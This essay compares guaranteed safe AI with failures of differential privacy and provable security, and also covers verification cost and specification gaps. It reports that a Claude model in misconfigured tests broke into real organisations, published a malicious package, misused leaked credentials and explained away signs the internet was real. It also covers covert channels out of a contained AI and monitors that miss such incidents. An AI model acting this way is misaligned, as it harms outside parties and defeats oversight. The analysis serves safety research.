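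- **The controller runs the program that the proof describes.** At each start, the hardware compares the program's cryptographic fingerprint with the one in the proof.
- **The proof covers the controller's arithmetic.** It includes rounding in single precision on the processor named in the file.
- **The sensor is accurate to within 1 litre.** A technician calibrates it every month.
- **Nobody else can operate the valve.** An outside team tried to take control of it for two weeks and failed.

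An assessor can see from this list that the valve alone uses up nearly all of the permitted risk, leaving about 0.1% for everything else. The last entry is the weakest, because two weeks of failed attempts can't show that the probability of a successful attack is below one in a thousand.

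## Does the privacy record count for or against guaranteed safe AI?

A list of assumptions like the one for the water tank can include only those its writers know they are making. Designers of private systems often left out the assumption that later failed, which seems to count against guaranteed safe AI. Yet neither the best-known critics of guaranteed safe AI nor its defenders seem to have discussed differential privacy. They argue about Mars landers, self-driving cars and viruses. The inference from private systems to AI, including the comparison on four points below, is therefore new, and neither side has endorsed or answered it.

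The privacy record seems to count heavily against certificates that an AI system cannot leak information or escape from isolation, because these claims can fail in the same ways as privacy claims. It counts much less against certificates for machinery with wide safety margins. It also gives some support to the general idea of guaranteed safe AI, since researchers found many of the privacy failures largely because the claims were precise enough to refute.

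### A page of proof and a decade of leaks

As Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a proof covers symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs, but not a short circuit or a defective transistor, and it did not cover the landing itself. According to the post, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

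Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, because predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the post objected that the proposals require a narrower proof, such as that a machine cannot make certain pathogens. Some supporters suggest an even easier task, proving that the machine makes only sequences from an approved list. The proof then has to show that the machine compares sequences with the list correctly, and biologists remain responsible for what is on it.

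Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, comes closest to the lesson from privacy in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds warns that if a verifier treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, its conclusions about a neural network will be "completely irrelevant". The warning is too strong for small networks, since Murray's repaired certifier confirmed nearly all the real-number certificates for handwritten digits, but nobody has shown that it is wrong for networks that run in 16 bits. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

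Differential privacy adds a track record to these worries. Its central theorem fits on a page and needs hardly any world model, and experts wrote much of the software. Even so, all four systems that Mironov examined in 2012 were broken, and in 2026 Cebere and colleagues were still finding violations in widely used libraries. A certificate for an AI system that runs a power grid would depend on far more. The hospital's total income relied on at least seven parts that the proof took for granted. If each of them has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are right is

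$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70.$$

If each of 50 parts independently has a 95% chance of being right, the probability that all of them are right is about 0.08. The 95% is invented, and a power grid could survive many small errors in the model of it. But a sceptic can fairly ask why engineers would get 50 parts right in a new field when they so often got one of seven wrong in a simple field like differential privacy.

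### Older disputes about proof

The philosopher James Fetzer made the general argument in his 1988 essay *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. The word "program" can mean an abstract object or a set of instructions that makes a physical machine do something. People can prove theorems about the abstract object, but a claim about what the machine will do is a prediction about the physical world, which only evidence can support. The hospital's two statements differ in the same way: statement (a) is that the mechanism on paper is private, and statement (b) is that the machine carries it out.

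The essay drew angry replies from computer scientists, but its central point is hard to dispute. Still, the point is little help in deciding which guarantees to rely on, because it applies equally to every verified program. CompCert and PINQ both ran on physical machines, but the later version of CompCert withstood extensive testing, while PINQ leaked a whole database. We need evidence about particular kinds of guarantee to distinguish such cases.

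Cryptography has more of that evidence. A typical security proof there shows that anyone who breaks a scheme in a specified way could also solve a mathematical problem that seems intractable. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised this practice in their 2007 journal article, *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. One of their examples is OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Its designers published a security argument in 1994, but Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that the argument did not establish the strong kind of security people had credited it with. Other cryptographers then found a valid proof for OAEP when used with RSA. Koblitz and Menezes wanted their colleagues to stop calling such results proofs of security, because "proof" suggests total certainty.

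OAEP's problem was in its mathematics, where differential privacy has had few problems, so SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, is a closer parallel. Cryptographers had proved versions of SSH secure, but they modelled decryption as a single step on a whole message. Real programs first decrypted a field that gave the message's length, then waited for that much data. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson sent data to an SSH program a little at a time and watched when it closed the connection. In about one attempt in 260,000, this revealed the decrypted length, and with it 32 bits of a secret message. The next year Paterson and Watson took this behaviour into account in a published security proof for another encryption mode.

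Cryptographers kept using proofs after such attacks but widened their definitions, much as Ratliff and Vadhan later did when they counted running time as an output. A sceptic could reply that the definitions always lagged behind the attacks. The attacks on SSH and PINQ did limited harm, so researchers could learn from them, but the same lag would be much worse if an attack were catastrophic.

### What precise claims made possible

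In a 2025 reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model of the world and that the model will have flaws. But every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more of them, or more doubtful ones, than other strategies do. Ammann says guaranteed safe AI has the advantage of making these beliefs explicit, so people can inspect and correct them.

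The privacy record supports part of this. When Sweeney found the governor's medical record in a database without names, the people who had released it could say that they had removed the names, as promised. Mironov, by contrast, could show that PINQ had broken a specific promise. A precise claim also lets researchers show that a repair is finished, as they did with the proof for interval refining.

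Counting known failures makes differential privacy look worse than older methods, because its failures are easier to identify. Researchers can find a violation by comparing code with a formula, whereas a vague promise of anonymity has few recorded bugs because it is unclear what would count as one. A better measure would compare how people fared when their data went through faulty differentially private systems with how they fared under older methods, but nobody seems to have made that comparison. At least some of the known errors, such as reporting an epsilon of 2 as 1, would still protect people far better than deleting their names.

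Ammann's argument is weaker for assumptions that nobody knows they are making. People can audit listed assumptions, but the list for the Laplace mechanism left out exact arithmetic, and the list for Fuzz left out constant-time addition.

Differentially private systems are a better guide to AI the more the two are alike in four respects: whether conservative margins can absorb an error, whether anyone can show by measurement that a claim is false, whether an adversary searches for the error, and whether people can repair the damage.

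### Margins

Developers can build a safety margin into a differentially private system. If they claim an epsilon of 1 but design for 0.5, the claim still holds if they underestimated the sensitivity by up to a factor of two. But rounding can cause infinite privacy loss, which no margin can cover.

The water tank tolerates error better, because the engineers can allow for doubt about the valve by setting a lower limit on the water level. Similarly, in Murray's certifier, a bounded rounding error uses up a bounded part of the margin.

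Finding a true bound can be much harder than finding a good approximation. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but modelling it with three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has a certified limit on the error of that approximation, so a proof about the simulated robot would not apply to the real one.

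A bound may also cover the wrong thing. In reply to Dickson on viruses, Ammann proposes to check every protein that a virus's DNA encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. The check needs only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, which is a good answer to the claim that we must simulate a whole body. It is also deliberately cautious, since it would block some useful gene therapies. But a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin or belonging to a virus that attacks crops. Extra caution about cell entry wouldn't prevent these harms, just as extra noise didn't prevent leaks through running time.

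Some guarantees for AI have no useful margin. Ammann describes guaranteed safe AI, for the most capable systems it covers, as a way to contain a system securely while still getting useful information out of it. One worry is that the system could hide a message in its answers. The proposed defence is to require a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

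That limit counts only the content of the answer. If an accomplice can distinguish 1,000 possible moments at which the answer arrives, its timing conveys up to

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

more. A 256-bit cryptographic key would take 26 answers. The proof that accompanies each answer could carry a message too, because a theorem usually has many proofs. Both leaks have simple repairs. The checker can release answers only at fixed times, as designers of private systems learned to do, and delete each proof after checking it. But a designer has to think of them, and a proof of the one-bit limit would be just as valid without them.

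### Measuring that a claim is false

Differential privacy is unusual because an outsider can refute a false epsilon by running the program repeatedly and counting its outputs. Some claims about physical systems are nearly as easy to test. Suppose engineers claim that a valve closes late once in a million uses, but the true rate is once in a thousand. A tester who closes it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one late closure. If the engineers were right, that chance would be only 0.3%, so a late closure would be strong evidence against their claim.

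The main claim of a safety certificate is much harder to test. Suppose a certificate promises at most one catastrophe in a thousand years when the real rate is one in a hundred. Ten years of operation would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and in the other 10% the error would be discovered only after a catastrophe. An assessor can learn more by testing premises such as the valve's closing time, if the certificate names them and someone can measure them.

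For some harms there is no such premise. Dickson asks what a model would have to contain to show that a chatbot's reply cannot spread misinformation, when the reader might post it online, email it to a stranger or put it in a political speech. A true statement can also mislead out of context. Ammann largely agrees here, saying the approach suits power grids, supply chains and other subjects that scientists understand well, but is not promising for chatbots. This narrows the disagreement considerably, but it also means the proposal leaves out much of what the leading AI systems now do.

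### Who is looking for the gap?

There seems to be no documented case in which someone outside research used a flaw in a differential privacy implementation to learn about a real person. Mironov, Haney and colleagues, and the others attacked systems to test them. The lack of documented cases is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence because an attacker who analyses published statistics privately leaves no trace, and few organisations let strangers send unlimited queries to valuable data. The privacy record therefore shows how often careful researchers can break such systems, but it provides very little evidence of how often anyone breaks them in practice.

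Many engineering guarantees have never been tested by someone determined to break them. Bridges built to engineers' design rules rarely collapse, and supporters of formal methods suggest translating those rules into a formal language so that a computer can check that a bridge follows them. This would catch honest mistakes. But the rules work partly because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that follows every rule but still collapses.

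An AI system may search in this way even if it has no harmful goal. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.

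Nobody had offered a proof that the tests were isolated, but one is easy to imagine. It would start from the premise that the test network has no route to the internet and conclude that no action by the model can affect an outside computer. The reasoning is valid, but the premise was false, so the conclusion would have been false from the start. One attempt to connect to an outside address before each test would probably have exposed the mistake.

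In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described what one model, Claude Mythos 5, did with the open connection. To publish a software package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, the model had to register with an email address. It tried to get money for a phone number so it could open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used a password or key leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

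The company found no sign that the model was pursuing anything except the exercise. It tried one route after another until something worked, and the real internet offered more routes than the test's designers had intended. This behavior is almost as bad for a guarantee as malice, because any gap between the assumed environment and the real one gives the model another route to try.

The false premise was only part of the failure. In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational mistakes, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with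 about 30% for two newer models.

Both sides can use this case. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, which supports containing AI systems instead of relying on their good behaviour. Its testing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, so Ammann is right that the alternatives to proof also rest on assumptions that can fail. But a sceptic can point out that nobody noticed the assumption about the network was wrong, even though it was far simpler than anything in a model of a power grid.

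Ammann limits the proposal to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new laws of physics. The limit is sensible, but it gives less protection than it might seem to, because neither the attacks on differentially private systems nor the escape onto the internet needed new physics. The attacks used rounding and running time, and the escape used an ordinary network connection.

### Repair after deployment

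Developers can fix a privacy library, but the fix protects only data released afterward. Anyone who kept a copy of earlier data releases can still attack them.

Physical control systems often allow a better approach. In a design that Ammann calls the black-box simplex architecture, the main controller only has to keep the system in a state from which a simpler backup controller can still recover, so nobody has to prove that the main controller is safe forever. In the water tank, at most 3 litres flow in per second. The backup needs 2 seconds to close the valve, during which up to 6 litres flow in, so it can recover from any level up to 94 litres. If a monitor checks the tank once a second, it can let the main controller continue whenever the level is 91 litres or less, because a second later the level will be at most 94. The proof is much easier because it only has to cover a short time ahead.

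The design works only if the backup can still recover from the state the system is in. Once a key or a copy of an AI system has gotten out, no backup controller can retrieve it. So when a guarantee has no useful margin, its failure often can't be repaired either.

People also have to notice the failure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for incidents of this kind, but missed some from tests that also had internet access. In August it found the fourth incident, seven months after it happened. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

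Its experiments with automatic monitors are more instructive. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. Another kind of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor that relies on information from the system it is watching can share that system's mistakes, which is a reason to give the tank's monitor its own water-level sensor.

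### Cheap proofs and their statements

For decades, the usual objection to formal verification was its cost. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted in *Prediction* that AI would make it vastly cheaper, and within a year this had largely happened. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete machine-checked proof in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

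Programs have also become easier to verify. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

These results make part of the sceptical case outdated. Dickson expected AI to be a major help with guarantees against serious threats only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, and considered modelling and specification the harder part.

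The work on Fermat's theorem shows why that part is different. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. A program then confirmed that this line matched Mathlib's own statement, whose meaning mathematicians agree on. The agents also checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. This suggests that AI systems can find mistakes in statements as well as in proofs. But a false lemma is eventually discovered because nobody can prove it or someone finds a counterexample, whereas a safety specification that omits a harm may still be provable, so trying to prove it may not expose the omission.

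In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But the measurements by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) in *Verified but Vacuous* also suggest that the bottleneck has moved there.

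Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that writes programs in Dafny, the language of Tobler and colleagues' certifier. On a standard set of small programming problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 1.9% had a proof obligation that referred to a separate specification, and 94.7% included no formal guarantee about their results. For programs without such a guarantee, the verifier had checked, among other things, that they were well formed and would finish, but not that their answers were right. The 1.9% figure partly reflects the method's design, which uses test cases instead of formal guarantees. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a useful guarantee written directly into a program would fail their check for references to a separate specification.

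A program that should return the largest number in a list illustrates the problem. Its specification may define "largest" correctly but never require the program's output to meet that definition. SmartNoise's covariance function had a similar fault, because it capped the data but then didn't use the capped values. In another version of the example, the specification does require the output to meet the definition, but the definition accepts any number that isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 and passes.

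Stricter rules helped only partly. In a second system, which Vempaty and colleagues built themselves, a program counted as verified only if it referred to its specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the tools that translated the programs were correct, the most likely explanation is that the specifications did not match the problems' requirements. These were short exercises with clear answers, and a specification for a power grid is unlikely to be easier to get right.

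"Verified" can therefore mean very different things. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but says that hearing a system is formally verified does not by itself inspire confidence. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. One argument is that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But engineers don't need to verify every possible system. They can choose designs that are easy to verify, as the developers of seL4 did.

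The choice of formal language also limits what people can prove. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people must state a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+, a popular language for describing systems, cannot express some properties. A TLA+ formula describes one sequence of states at a time, such as a traffic light turning green, then yellow, then red. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of outputs on two datasets, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. The hospital could prove in TLA+ that its program never crashes and always publishes on time, but that proof would not show how much the published count reveals about Alice.
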